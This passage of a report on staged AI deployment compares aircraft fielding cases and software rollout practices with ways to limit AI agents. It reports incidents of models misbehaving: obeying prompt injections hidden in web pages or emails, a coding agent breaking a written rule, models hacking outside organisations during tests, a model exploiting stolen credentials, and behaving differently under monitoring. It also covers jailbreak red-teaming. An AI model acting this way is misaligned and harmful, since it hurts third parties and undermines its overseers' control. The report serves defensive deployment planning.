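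By 2026 the limits depended on the individual aircraft. Janes reported that the Navy and Air Force fleets were still under the 30-minute rule in September 2025. When the carrier George H. W. Bush sailed in March 2026, it took three Ospreys with what the air wing's commander called "essentially fully matured" gearboxes. He said many of the restrictions no longer applied to those three, according to McDonald (2026), in *CMV-22B Ospreys deploy with Bush despite flight restrictions*. Defense Daily's *V-22 Official Expects Normal Ospreys Ops Return By End Of 2026* reports that the programme's manager expected the whole fleet to return to unrestricted flying by the end of that year.

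The improved gearboxes will take much longer to reach every aircraft. Manufacturers melt the steel for the new gears three times to remove impurities, and the programme office had hoped to start fitting them in summer 2025. The Marine Corps now expects to finish replacing its gearboxes by January 2033, according to Shephard's *USMC advances MV-22B Osprey safety and reliability upgrades*. It received the last of its 359 Ospreys on 28 July 2026, so it bought the entire fleet before it could fix the gearboxes. NAVAIR has also ordered 73 sensor kits that monitor gearbox vibration to detect worn parts before they fail, which would have been useful when the aircraft entered service 19 years ago.

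### The Chinook HC2

In the early 1990s the RAF sent its Chinook helicopters back to Boeing for an upgrade to the HC2 standard. The upgraded engines had a computerised control system called FADEC (Full Authority Digital Electronic Control). Testers at Boscombe Down, the Ministry of Defence's aircraft test centre, could not verify the FADEC software. *The Mull of Kintyre Review* (Philip, Forsyth and colleagues, 2011) reports that in 1993 the test centre told the ministry it could not support the helicopter's release and called the risk "unquantifiable".

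The contractor EDS-Scicon had also tried to check the software, but gave up after examining less than 20 per cent of the code and finding 485 anomalies, according to Computer Weekly's *Chinook report slams flawed MoD procurement methods*. Many anomalies in code are harmless, but the company warned that one potential flaw might at some point make the system operate incorrectly.

The ministry released the Chinook helicopter without its testers' support. On 9 November 1993 Sir Donald Spiers, the Controller Aircraft, signed an interim release that made the testers' recommended limits compulsory. The Assistant Chief of the Air Staff issued the RAF's own Release to Service soon afterwards, with essentially the same restrictions.

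One limit was a maximum weight of 18 tonnes, so that the helicopter could still land safely if an engine failed. Nobody could verify the software or tell how likely a failure was, so it was sensible to reduce the harm a failure would do. Crews also had to make extra checks before each flight and land as soon as possible if an engine behaved strangely. A separate icing limit barred crews from flying in cloud or fog below +4°C because the testers had not finished their cold-weather trials. As those trials progressed, the ministry relaxed the limit in steps, and from July 1994 crews could fly in icing conditions down to the target of -6°C.

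Engines sometimes shut down or surged without a command from the pilot, mostly while the helicopter was on the ground. The flight manual was incomplete, and some of the malfunction procedures were wrong. Aircrew who spoke to Philip and colleagues called the introduction rushed, fraught and chaotic. 18 Squadron, which flew from Germany, insisted that pilots complete 40 hours on the HC2 before operational flights, and warned that it might turn down up to half of its tasks. 7 Squadron, which supplied the helicopters for Northern Ireland, did not have that freedom, because attacks on troops travelling by road had made the Chinook indispensable there.

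Shortly before the first HC2 went to Northern Ireland, Boscombe Down stopped its own test flights because it did not understand the malfunctions. Philip and colleagues explain that such pauses were not unusual and did not cancel a release already in force. Even so, front-line RAF crews were carrying passengers in a type of helicopter that the test centre had stopped flying. The Chinook Justice Campaign, which represents relatives of the dead, has published an internal memo recommending that the ministry ground the fleet because of the software.

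The helicopter ZD576 had flown for 57 hours since its upgrade when it arrived in Northern Ireland on 31 May 1994. Its captain, Flight Lieutenant Jonathan Tapper, felt unprepared to fly the new version and had asked for a delay, but his superiors refused. On 2 June he and his crew set off for Inverness with 25 police, army and intelligence staff. The helicopter flew into a hillside on the Mull of Kintyre, in the west of Scotland, killing all 29 people on board.

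No inquiry has established the cause of the crash. The RAF's board of inquiry thought it most likely that the pilots had chosen too slow a rate of climb, but it did not find them negligent. Two senior officers who reviewed its report overruled it and found both pilots grossly negligent. The engineer who examined the wreckage found no evidence of a malfunction that could have contributed, apart from a possible fault in the radar altimeter, but he could not confirm that the helicopter had been working properly. Nobody has shown that FADEC caused a Chinook accident, though a defence minister went further in 1999 and told Parliament that it never had (Hansard, 1999).

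In 2011 Philip and colleagues recommended that the ministry set aside the finding of negligence, because the RAF's own rules required "absolutely no doubt whatsoever" before it blamed dead aircrew. They agreed with the original board that the evidence did not support a firm conclusion about the cause. Liam Fox, the defence secretary who commissioned the review, has since said the ministry may have misled him and the review team, according to Channel 4 News' *Chinook crash*.

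ZD576 had no cockpit voice recorder or flight data recorder. The ministry had already decided to fit them to its Chinooks, but it did not sign the contract until October 1996 and finished the work in 2002. It therefore introduced a helicopter that had known and unexplained faults but no equipment to record what happened in an accident. The ministry issued the full release in September 1998, after the manufacturer had updated the engine software. Philip and colleagues report that the problems were largely solved and that the HC2 came to be regarded as highly successful.

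### Rules for AI after fielding

The clearest American rule on when a modified system needs new approval applies to autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. Under the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, reissued in 2023, a group of senior officials must approve such a weapon before development and again before fielding, unless it belongs to an exempt category. A variant of an approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so substantially that they fall outside the earlier approval. Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, part of a US defence toolkit for responsible AI, quotes this requirement.

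The rule covers changes in a weapon's surroundings as well as in its software. For example, if an enemy is expected to use a new kind of jamming, a variant of the weapon may need a new review even if its algorithms haven't changed. Someone has to decide whether a retrained model is "substantially" different, and a programme that wants to avoid months of review has a reason to decide that it isn't. The directive also requires testing after software changes, including, where feasible, automated regression tests to check that existing functions still work.

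The toolkit covers a much wider range of AI, including systems that have nothing to do with weapons. Under the toolkit, programme teams should keep testing after fielding and watch for shifts in the data, new uses, misuse, and operators who lose skills because the machine does the work. They should have a procedure for switching off a system or returning it to an earlier version if it behaves in unintended ways. They should also decide in advance when to retire it, and record near misses so that other projects can learn from them. This is sound advice, but the toolkit is a checklist and does not specify how much exposure a team needs, what share of failures its monitoring should catch, or what error rate should lead to withdrawal.

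Britain's main policy is JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on dependable AI. It covers AI systems throughout their lives, including use in service and later updates, and works alongside the existing safety rules for aircraft, ships and other equipment. For an aircraft, those rules include the Release to Service, a document that defines the configuration crews may fly. Putting a new AI model in a safety-related system would presumably require amending it. An office tool that summarises documents has no equivalent release document, so the quality of its testing after fielding depends much more on the team in charge.

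### Does early fielding pay?

Urgent need can be a strong argument for fielding equipment early. In Northern Ireland in 1994, grounding the Chinooks would have put more soldiers on roads where they had been attacked. Philip and colleagues felt unable to criticise the decision to deploy the HC2, even though they knew about its malfunctions. A fair assessment of early fielding has to include the risks of going without the equipment, which accident reports seldom cover. But urgent need can also weaken the operating limits. 7 Squadron had the most urgent and dangerous work and was the least free to refuse a flight, so its crews had the least time to get used to the helicopter.

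There is also good evidence that use by ordinary crews reveals faults that earlier testing misses. The National Audit Office's *Accepting equipment off-contract and into service* (2000) studied major British equipment accepted over five years. Ninety per cent of projects held further trials after the ministry had accepted the equipment from the manufacturer and before it entered service, and 40 per cent of those trials revealed problems in meeting the military requirement. The auditors warned that specialist test staff may not use equipment the way service personnel do. Still, these were trials, so they support letting ordinary users try equipment early, which an armed force can do without issuing it to everyone.

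The three aircraft are famous because things went wrong, so the audit is also a useful check on them. Only 40 per cent of equipment fully met the operational requirements when the ministry accepted it from manufacturers. In about half of the remaining cases, the ministry granted a concession, which released the manufacturer from correcting the shortfall. In the other half, it attached a proviso, which required the manufacturer to fix the problem at its own expense. Some provisos later became concessions. The auditors found that taking equipment into service before acceptance was complete could weaken the ministry's bargaining position, and that operational use could make warranties hard to enforce. They identified £60 million in costs from equipment that did not fully meet requirements.

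The auditors nevertheless recommended looking for ways to use provisos more, because provisos let troops benefit from equipment early while the manufacturer remains responsible for any faults in it. This seems right, as long as that responsibility is enforced. One way to enforce it is to withhold money, as the Pentagon did on the F-35. Another is to make the release temporary, as the US Army does, with an annual review and at most two extensions.

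Without such pressure, restrictions can last for years. The Chinook had an interim release for almost five years. The Osprey's 30-minute limit dates from March 2024, and two years later the Navy had eased the restrictions on only some aircraft. A long restriction may still be working as intended while engineers prepare a repair, but it becomes expensive when the factory keeps building the faulty version. The F-35 and the Osprey both show that a limit on flying needs to come with a limit on the number built, and that a "low rate" of more than 140 aircraft a year does little to limit that number.

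The Army's 2026 reform is meant to get equipment to soldiers faster. Before adopting it, the Army ran a six-month pilot involving 26 programmes and a control group. McCallum, who leads materiel release policy for the Army, calls the pilot a clear success and reports less paperwork and faster decisions. One drone programme delivered more than eight months sooner. The control group makes this better evidence than most procurement reforms have. But McCallum gives no figures for defects or accidents after delivery, and six months is too short to learn much about either. The V-22's deadliest gearbox failure, for example, came 16 years after the Marine Corps declared the aircraft ready.

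## What changes when the system is software

In *The Right Stuff for AI* (2023), Michael O'Connor, a US Space Force officer and former flight test engineer, proposed that developers bring AI into use the way test pilots bring aircraft into use. They would start in the "heart of the envelope" and work outwards in steps. An aircraft's first flight is often only a take-off, a short circuit of the airfield and a landing. O'Connor's envelope for an AI system would cover how it may behave as well as where people should use it. Software could enforce these limits, or at least warn the operator of a breach.

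O'Connor admitted that the comparison has weaknesses. An AI system's envelope may have many more dimensions than an aircraft's, and it may keep changing if the system learns in service. The same input can produce different outputs. He did not know whether AI is inherently hard to analyse, or whether engineers lack the right instruments and the decades of experience that aviation has. He also pointed out that software companies tolerate more risk because developers can fix software much faster than a flawed aircraft, and because software failures had rarely killed anyone.

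The general procedure seems right for AI. The difficulty is in choosing the steps without anything like a flutter test's damping curve.

### Design faults and sudden changes

Software does not wear out the way engines do. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, explains that a program's faults are there from the beginning. Each input produces either a correct or an incorrect answer, and failures appear random because inputs arrive unpredictably from the outside world.

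A month without incidents is therefore weaker evidence of reliability for a program than for a pump. A month of running shows that the pump's bearings and seals can last that long, but repeating the same thousand jobs on a program every day adds little evidence after the first day. Repetition is somewhat more informative with a language model, which usually chooses its words partly at random and can fail at a task it completed yesterday. Even so, the 520,000 tasks in the running example are much better evidence if the 20 organisations do varied work, so the developer should count kinds of task as well as tasks.

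The computer scientist David Parnas, who had just resigned from a panel advising on President Reagan's missile-defence programme, described another difference in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985). In traditional engineering, a small change in input causes a small change in output as long as the parts stay within their normal range, so engineers can test a few points and use mathematics to fill the gaps. Software has an enormous number of separate states, and the functions that describe it are not continuous, so a program that handles files of 300 and 320 pages may crash on one of 310.

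Parnas was writing about programs that people wrote line by line. A language model is smoother in one respect, because its internal calculations are mostly continuous. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) analyses models with Taylor expansion, a standard way of approximating smooth functions. But a model's input is text, which changes by whole characters and words. The paper's review of earlier work describes models as extremely sensitive to small changes in wording that don't change the meaning.

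*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) measured how much accuracy fell when test questions were given typos, extra spaces and other changes that left the correct answers the same. Under the most harmful changes to individual words, accuracy averaged over six multiple-choice tests fell by 6.5 points for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 points for OpenAI's GPT-5. The researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, which may have made it look worse, and both companies have since released newer models. Even the most harmful paraphrasing lowered Claude's accuracy by only 0.4 points. The study also measured wrong answers to test questions, which are very different from unauthorised actions. Still, a developer that tests its agent only on tidy requests will not see a drop like this until customers use the agent.

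In a staged release, safe behaviour at two points does not guarantee safe behaviour between them. If an agent is safe on ten-minute tasks and on four-hour tasks, the developer still has to test it on one-hour tasks. Similarly, adding a tenth tool may be a large step even if the agent already has nine.

### One fault in every copy

If one Osprey has a gear made of flawed steel, the next aircraft may have a sound one. But every copy of a program has the same design faults, and one input can trigger them in all of the copies.

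On 19 July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the version of its Windows software released in February had one part that expected 21 inputs and another that supplied only 20. The company's tests missed the mismatch because the test files accepted any value for the 21st input, so the program never had to read it. The first few updates sent to customers also accepted any value and caused no trouble. The 19 July update required a specific value, so the software tried to read an input that did not exist, which caused the crash.

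Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that the update was live for only 78 minutes. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* cites Microsoft's estimate that about 8.5 million devices crashed. That was less than 1 per cent of Windows machines, but the crashes disrupted hospitals and airlines. Five months of normal operation had provided no evidence about the 21st input, because nothing had used it.

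AI systems that make decisions about people have a similar problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) summarises earlier research showing that when many institutions use the same model, its errors are perfectly correlated between them. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) points out that an applicant whom the model wrongly rejects at one firm therefore gains little by applying to another that uses it.

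Different models often make the same mistakes, so using several helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on a set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

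The researchers also simulated a job market in which each of 20 firms interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had ranked people at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would have had no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent had none. Some agreement between firms is legitimate, because a weak applicant should do badly everywhere, but 20 independent judgements would have left far fewer applicants without an interview.

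A developer therefore cannot multiply the chances of failure of two copies of a model, as the ETOPS table does for two engines. A second model that checks the first may also miss some of the same errors, particularly if it comes from the same company. When one customer finds a serious fault, the developer should assume that every customer has it and be able to stop every copy.

### Growth and attack

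A fleet of aircraft can grow only as fast as factories build them, but use of a hosted AI system, which runs on servers that the developer controls, is limited mainly by computing capacity. Suppose the developer's own staff run 10,000 tasks a day, and the public runs 10 million on the first day of general release. At one serious event per million tasks, serious events would rise from one every 100 days to ten a day, with the same staff to investigate them. Limiting the number of customers does not fully prevent this, because one customer can automate its requests. The developer also needs a cap on daily tasks.

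A failure rate measured in a trial without attackers is much less stable than an engine's shutdown rate, because an attacker who finds the input that causes a one-in-a-million failure can send it a thousand times.

Releasing a repair slowly can also be dangerous. *Safe Software Deployment* (2024), a guide from the American agencies CISA and FBI and Australia's ACSC, warns that attackers can study a security patch to find the flaw it fixes, then attack machines that have not yet been patched. The guide asks manufacturers to consider how fast to release urgent fixes compared with routine updates. The cautious choice may be to release a fix to everyone quickly, even though any mistake in it would also reach everyone.

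A model may also behave differently when it appears to be under test, which is partly why evidence from ordinary use is valuable. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) examines this possibility by comparing models told that someone is monitoring them with models told that nobody is.

### Published weights

A developer can withdraw a hosted model by switching it off on its own servers. If the developer has published the weights, it can close the download page but cannot delete the copies people already have. It can only warn those users and offer a replacement, and they can keep using the old model.

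When anyone can download a model's weights, the developer's limits on its use also become advice. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) presents Evon, a model for Indian languages released this way. The developer recommends that organisations isolate the model's tools from other systems, require confirmation before consequential actions, and keep human review for irreversible decisions. These are good limits for an agent, but the developer cannot enforce them on other people's computers.

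A developer that plans to publish a model's weights should therefore do its staging before publishing them. It can run the model as a hosted service first, but that trial may test a safer system than the one it intends to publish. A hosted service may filter requests and answers, while someone who downloads the model can run it without the filters or train it to stop refusing. The developer also needs to test the model with its safeguards removed before publication.

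Publishing a model's weights lets outside researchers study the exact model and customers keep using it if the developer closes. But the developer cannot reverse the decision, so it should demand stronger evidence than it would for a general release of a hosted model.

### What software makes easier

A hosted system also gives its developer controls that a dam builder lacks. One is the *feature flag*, a setting that turns a function on or off for chosen users without installing a new program. The developer in the running example could let three organisations use the agent to send email, then turn email off for one of them after a complaint. CISA, the FBI and the ACSC suggest dividing customers into "Stable" and "Early Access" groups, so that customers can match new features to their tolerance for risk. But ten flags allow 1,024 combinations of settings, and the developer will probably test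 only a few.

Good records are also much easier to keep. The Chinook that crashed on the Mull of Kintyre had no flight data recorder, but a hosted service can log nearly every request, answer and use of a tool. Evon's developer recommends recording the model version and settings too, so that investigators can work out which system was running. Logs can leak sensitive details, so *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends removing those details and restricting access. Even a complete log does not show which of its entries record a serious event.

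A company can reverse a software release very quickly. Google's *Canarying Releases* describes *blue/green deployment*, in which a company runs two complete copies of its service. One handles customers' requests while the other holds the new release. The company switches versions, or switches back, by redirecting traffic. Running both copies takes twice the resources. The Australian government's *Statement 36* advises agencies to automate the return to the last stable version for critical failures they have defined in advance, and to leave other failures to human judgement.

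Going back to the old software doesn't undo what the new software did. CrowdStrike withdrew its update in 78 minutes, but many machines were already stuck in a cycle of crashing and restarting. The company reported that about 99 per cent of its Windows sensors were online ten days later. Similarly, a developer can restore the previous version of an AI agent in seconds but can't recall an email the new version has already sent.

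Developers can also test a new model in a *shadow deployment*, which *AI Application Operations* (2026) describes as running the new model alongside the current one without affecting the current one's outputs. This works well for a model that classifies documents but is harder for an agent, because each action affects what the agent sees next. If the shadow agent sent its emails, customers would get emails from both agents, but if it sent nothing, it would never see the replies. To test more than the first few steps, the developer would have to simulate the customer's systems.

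Developers can gather evidence faster by running thousands of copies of a model at once. This helps with moderately rare failures, but even 10,000 copies are not enough for the rarest ones. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system fails on average once in 10 billion hours, a single copy would be expected to run for more than a million years before failing. With 10,000 copies, the first failure would still take about 114 years.

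### Canary releases

In a *canary release*, a developer sends a small part of a service's traffic to a new version and compares its results with those of the old version, known as the control. If the new version does worse, the developer returns that traffic to the old one. Otherwise, the developer increases the new version's share. The name comes from the canaries that miners took underground to warn them of gas.

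A limited release often goes to customers the developer trusts, while a canary release needs a representative sample of users. Running the old and new versions at the same time also makes the comparison fairer. Google warns that if a company replaces the whole system on a Monday and compares the results with the weekend's, it may just be measuring how people's habits differ between weekdays and weekends.

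Suppose the agent is already in general release at 10 million tasks a day, and the developer wants to replace it with a new version. The old version fails to finish one task in 200. The new one has a bug that doubles this to one in 100, and it also takes an unauthorised action about once per million tasks. The developer plans to spend one day at each stage.

| Share of traffic | Tasks on the new version | Extra unfinished tasks expected | Unauthorised actions expected |
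|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 100,000 | 500 | 0.1 |
| 5 per cent | 500,000 | 2,500 | 0.5 |
| 25 per cent | 2,500,000 | 12,500 | 2.5 |
| 100 per cent | 10,000,000 | 50,000 | 10 |

On the first day, the new version would leave about 1,000 tasks unfinished, compared with 500 for the same number of tasks on the old version. The developer would probably notice within hours, but only if it counted the two versions separately, because the failure rate for the whole service would rise from 0.5 to just 0.505 per cent.

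If the developer fixed this bug but not the other, the new version would have a 55 per cent chance of completing the 1 and 5 per cent stages without a single unauthorised action. The developer would then move to 25 per cent with an apparently clean record. (The section on relaxing limits covers the statistics.)

Testing also tends to expose frequent faults first. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli discuss, a program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after programmers removed the first bug, and on 0.26 per cent after the third. Removing three more bugs only lowered the rate to 0.08 per cent. Parnas observed that companies release software when they are finding new errors slowly enough for management to accept. That is a sensible test for ordinary bugs, but companies can learn little from it about how serious the remaining ones are.

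Canary releases also work best when harm is proportional to traffic. In Google's example, a version that fails on 20 per cent of the requests it receives, but receives 5 per cent of all requests, causes an overall error rate of 1 per cent. According to a footnote, the calculation does not cover incidents such as data leaks. An agent that receives 1 per cent of the traffic could still leak a customer's entire database.

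The method needs some changes for agents. Google recommends that a canary last at least as long as one unit of work, so if an agent works on three-day projects, its canary should last at least three days. Developers should probably divide traffic by organisation rather than by task. If they divide it by task, the old and new agents may work on the same files, and a mistake by one may look like a failure of the other. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* suggests going back to the old version if the agent's pattern of tool use becomes abnormal. Like engine shutdowns, unusual tool use may happen often enough to give a warning before a serious event.

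Canary testing would have caught CrowdStrike's faulty update, because the affected machines crashed soon after loading it. A trial on a few hundred machines would have been enough, and even a trial on 1 per cent of the 8.5 million affected devices would have crashed only about 85,000. The company has since introduced canary testing for these updates, followed by release to successively larger groups with a wait after each step.

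There is little public evidence on how much canary releases help overall. Google Cloud reports that Waze, a navigation app, estimates that canaries can prevent a quarter of all its incidents, including most of those that affect users. Google owns Waze and sells cloud services, so the estimate is not independent. Australia's *Statement 35* already requires government agencies to phase in AI systems, and suggests splitting traffic between versions or starting with some of the users. *Continuous Deployment for RAI*, guidance from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, warns that frequent releases make it harder to track changes and their effects.

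### Robots, vehicles and agents

O'Connor expected the distinction between software and aircraft to become less clear as AI moved into vehicles. A robot or driverless car can injure people, and a fault in its software is present in every machine running the same version. Its developer can install a new model across the whole fleet overnight, but restoring the old model cannot undo a collision that has already happened.

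Parnas described *hybrid systems*, which combine continuous and discrete parts. Engineers can analyse such a system by applying ordinary mathematics within each operating state, if there are only a few states. A robot's brakes and motors may suit this approach, but the AI model that controls it does not. Engineers can still use conventional methods to limit the robot's speed, force and weight, as long as the model cannot override the limits. The Chinook's weight limit served the same purpose.

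An AI agent can delete records, make payments or log in to another company's server. A developer can give it limits that do not depend on its judgement, such as an account that can only read files, a maximum payment, or a rule that a person must approve every deletion. It seems reasonable to widen permission for reversible actions as quickly as developers release software, but to be as careful with irreversible ones as engineers are with machinery.

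### Differences and their consequences

| How software differs | Consequence for a staged release |
|---|---|
| Its faults are in the design from the start | Count the variety of tasks as well as their number |
| A small change in input can cause a large change in output | Test between the points already tested, and treat each new tool as a separate step |
| Every copy has the same faults | Be able to stop all copies, and do not rely on a similar model as an independent check |
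| Use can grow a thousandfold in a day | Cap daily tasks as well as the number of users |
| Some users attack it | Do not apply failure rates from friendly users to everyone, and consider releasing urgent security fixes faster |
| A model may behave differently under test | Collect evidence from ordinary use |
| Published weights cannot be recalled | Do the staging first, and test without safeguards before publication |
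| A hosted service can have different limits for each user | Relax one limit for one group at a time |
| A hosted service can log almost everything | Record versions, settings and tool use, and protect private data |
| A developer can quickly restore an old version | Automate this for failures defined in advance, and plan separately for harm that remains |
| Old and new versions can run side by side | Use canaries to find frequent faults, but not as proof that serious events are rare |

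## Setting the first limits and choosing the first users

An AI developer has nothing like a damping curve to guide it, so it has to choose its first limits by working out what harm each one would prevent and what drawbacks it would have.

### Seven kinds of limit

Limits on *users* mainly prevent deliberate misuse. Google's Fairwind Program gives security teams early access to powerful models. According to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*, Google vets each organisation, admits only approved teams, and forbids them to resell or share their access. Honest people who don't qualify have to wait. The developer also loses some evidence about the mistakes ordinary customers make, because careful experts don't make them.

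A limit on *subject matter* keeps a widely available model from helping with the most dangerous kinds of work. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with filters that screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. An older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers those requests instead. Anthropic says that this happens in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average, but most requests about biology and chemistry go to the older model, so a biologist may hardly get to use Fable 5 at work.

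*Tools and permissions* determine what an agent can do to the systems it reaches. An agent with read-only access to files may misunderstand a contract but can't delete it. The drawback is that a person has to do the last step, such as sending the email or making the payment.

*Network reach* is the set of machines an agent can contact, and limiting it protects people who never agreed to take part in the trial. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists incidents from 2026 in which this limit failed at several developers. In one, Meta's Muse model hacked another company after a misconfiguration during a security test let it onto the internet. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. These were tests rather than releases, so a developer needs the limit even before its own staff start using the model. It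 should also check the limit by trying to connect to the outside from the agent's own machine. A tight limit makes agents less useful, though, because they do much of their work by looking things up, installing software and using online services.

The limit on *how long an agent may work unattended* affects how far the agent can take a mistake before a person sees it. Developers may loosen this limit without thinking of it as one. With Gemini 4 Argon, announced on 30 September 2026, Google raised the maximum length of a single output from 64,000 tokens (pieces of words) to a million. Google presented this as a way to handle harder problems, and it probably is, but it also lets the model do about 16 times as much before it stops. Shorter limits take more of people's time, since somebody has to read what the agent has done and approve the next step.

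A cap on *volume* limits how often rare failures happen. If the agent in the running example causes one serious event per million tasks, a cap of 40,000 tasks a day limits such events to an average of one every 25 days. The cap also slows the collection of evidence in proportion. Some volume limits are due to a shortage of computing capacity, not safety concerns, and a developer will lift them when capacity grows, regardless of the safety evidence. For example, Anthropic planned to include Fable 5 in its subscriptions for only two weeks, and to restore it as a standard part of them once it had enough computing capacity.

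Finally, a developer can limit where people use a model or where the model runs. It might offer an agent only in countries where it has staff on call and understands the law, although users can disguise their location. Limits on where the model runs help protect the weights from theft. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. The company has to pay for this separate infrastructure, and its researchers presumably find it less convenient to use.

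### How to enforce a limit

A developer can train the model to stay within a limit, filter its inputs and outputs, or enforce the limit with ordinary software that the model does not control.

Training is the most flexible method, because a well-trained model can apply a limit in situations that no rule covers. Google trained Argon to respect the boundaries of the system it works in and to stop and ask for human confirmation, according to Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon*. But training doesn't work every time. In Google's tests, Argon obeyed malicious instructions hidden in web pages, code or emails in 0.7 per cent of cases. At that rate, an attacker who got a thousand such instructions in front of the model could expect about seven to succeed. Written instructions to a model also fail sometimes. Tech Trenches' critical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* describes a coding agent that twice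 uploaded code to a shared server, against a rule written in capital letters.

Filters are separate programs, often AI models themselves, that check requests and answers. They are useful because an attacker has to fool both the filter and the model. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that gets past the safeguards on almost any forbidden request. They found none in more than 1,000 hours. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test, and Anthropic thinks preventing universal jailbreaks completely is probably impossible. It aims to make attacks slow and expensive enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale.

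Filters also stop legitimate work. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic expected fewer harmless requests to trigger the filters as testing continued after launch.

The most reliable limits are those, such as account permissions, that don't depend on the judgement of the model or a filter. Tech Trenches writes that "rules are requests and hooks in code are laws", which is a good rule of thumb but slightly overstated, because the software that enforces a limit can have bugs, and people can set it up wrongly, as in the Muse test. A model that is good at finding security flaws may also find one in its own restrictions. In the July attack on the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI's model used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in the company's servers. The developer should therefore run the enforcing software on a separate machine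 that the agent cannot change.

This kind of enforcement works for limits on tools, network access, time and volume, because a computer can check an address or count tasks. It helps little with limits on subject matter, because a question about a virus may come from a vaccine researcher or from somebody planning an attack, and account permissions cannot distinguish the two. For those limits, the developer has to rely on training, filters and knowing who the user is.

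### The X-62A's safety trips

In late 2022 the US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, let machine-learning models fly a fighter jet. They used the X-62A VISTA, a heavily modified two-seat F-16 on which the Air Force Test Pilot School tests experimental control systems. In September 2023, an AI model flew the aircraft in a mock dogfight against a human pilot.

The models flew under a much older safety system. The Air Current reports that the system monitors more than 200 limits and that engineers first proved it in the late 1990s. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot. In 2022 the school gave the aircraft more computing power to run the models but did not change the safety trips. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, called the models "completely unproven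 robots" but said that every test flight had counted as low risk, meaning no more dangerous than normal flying in an F-16.

The Air Force could take this approach because it had more than twenty years of experience with the trips and only had to show that they worked whatever the models did, not that the models flew safely. That case is much easier to make than one that depends on understanding a neural network.

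The trips also act before the aircraft reaches a limit, because the aircraft needs room to recover. Gray said that after a trip things still look bad at first, then slowly get better. An AI developer can leave a similar margin. If a customer would be in trouble after an agent changed 1,000 records by mistake, the agent should have to stop well before that.

Some parts of the method are hard to copy. The X-62A's safety system can return the aircraft to a safe condition, which is stable flight with a pilot in control. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave the customer with two incomplete copies, which is worse than finishing or never starting. The developer has to create a safe condition first, for example by making the agent work on a copy until a person accepts the result. The X-62A also carries a safety pilot on every flight, but people can't watch every task of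 an agent that handles 10 million a day. A paused task therefore has to be able to wait safely for hours until a person can attend to it.

Engineers also know which physical quantities endanger an aircraft. Software can count the files an AI agent deletes and block unknown addresses, but it can't measure whether an email the agent wrote is misleading. An AI developer can therefore build good trips for some of the ways its agent might fail, but will need weaker methods for the rest.

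### Staff, partners, then everyone

Most developers start with their own staff, who know the system, can report problems directly and are under the company's control. Thousands of Google's developers were using Argon by the time the company announced the model, according to Mint's *Google unveils Gemini 4 Argon*.

Internal use can still be risky, because staff may connect a new model to the company's most important systems. In one demonstration, a team of Argon agents found and applied ways to save memory across Google's data centres. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google’s new AI model* reports that this freed more than 300 tebibytes (about 330 trillion bytes). The work was useful, but a bad mistake could have disrupted services that the public relies on. A developer therefore needs to set limits for its own staff too.

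Vetted partners usually get access next. In the running example, the developer chooses 20 organisations to get evidence from outside its offices while keeping the number of users manageable. In 2026 developers also used this stage to give defenders a head start. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes early access for governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications services, so that they can find and fix flaws before attackers have equally good tools.

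A head start for defenders can be valuable. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, which the company gave to its partners, had found thousands of serious security flaws. One had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. But defenders benefit only if they can install the repairs before attackers exploit the flaws. Axios reports that in a test Mythos took 31 minutes to write an attack on a Windows flaw that was already public. A hospital may take weeks to update its computers, so a two-week head start would help software makers more than hospitals.

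Large security companies are good partners for defence because they can repair a lot of important software. But they have expert staff and good backups, so their results may not show how the agent behaves at a small law firm. To learn that, the developer needs to include some small law firms.

### Four releases in 2026

The table compares how three developers handled models with strong cyber capabilities. OpenAI described the plan for its model in *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026), and Axios reported on the cyber limits in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

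| Model | Date and first users | What the developer restricted | Stated reason | What widened access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April: 11 named partners and more than 40 other organisations | The whole model | It could find and exploit software flaws better than almost any person | Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations |
| Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | 9 June: Mythos 5 for users of Mythos Preview, Fable 5 for everyone | In Fable 5, cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities | The unrestricted model could help people cause serious harm | New filters made Fable 5 possible; verification programmes later admitted more users to Mythos |
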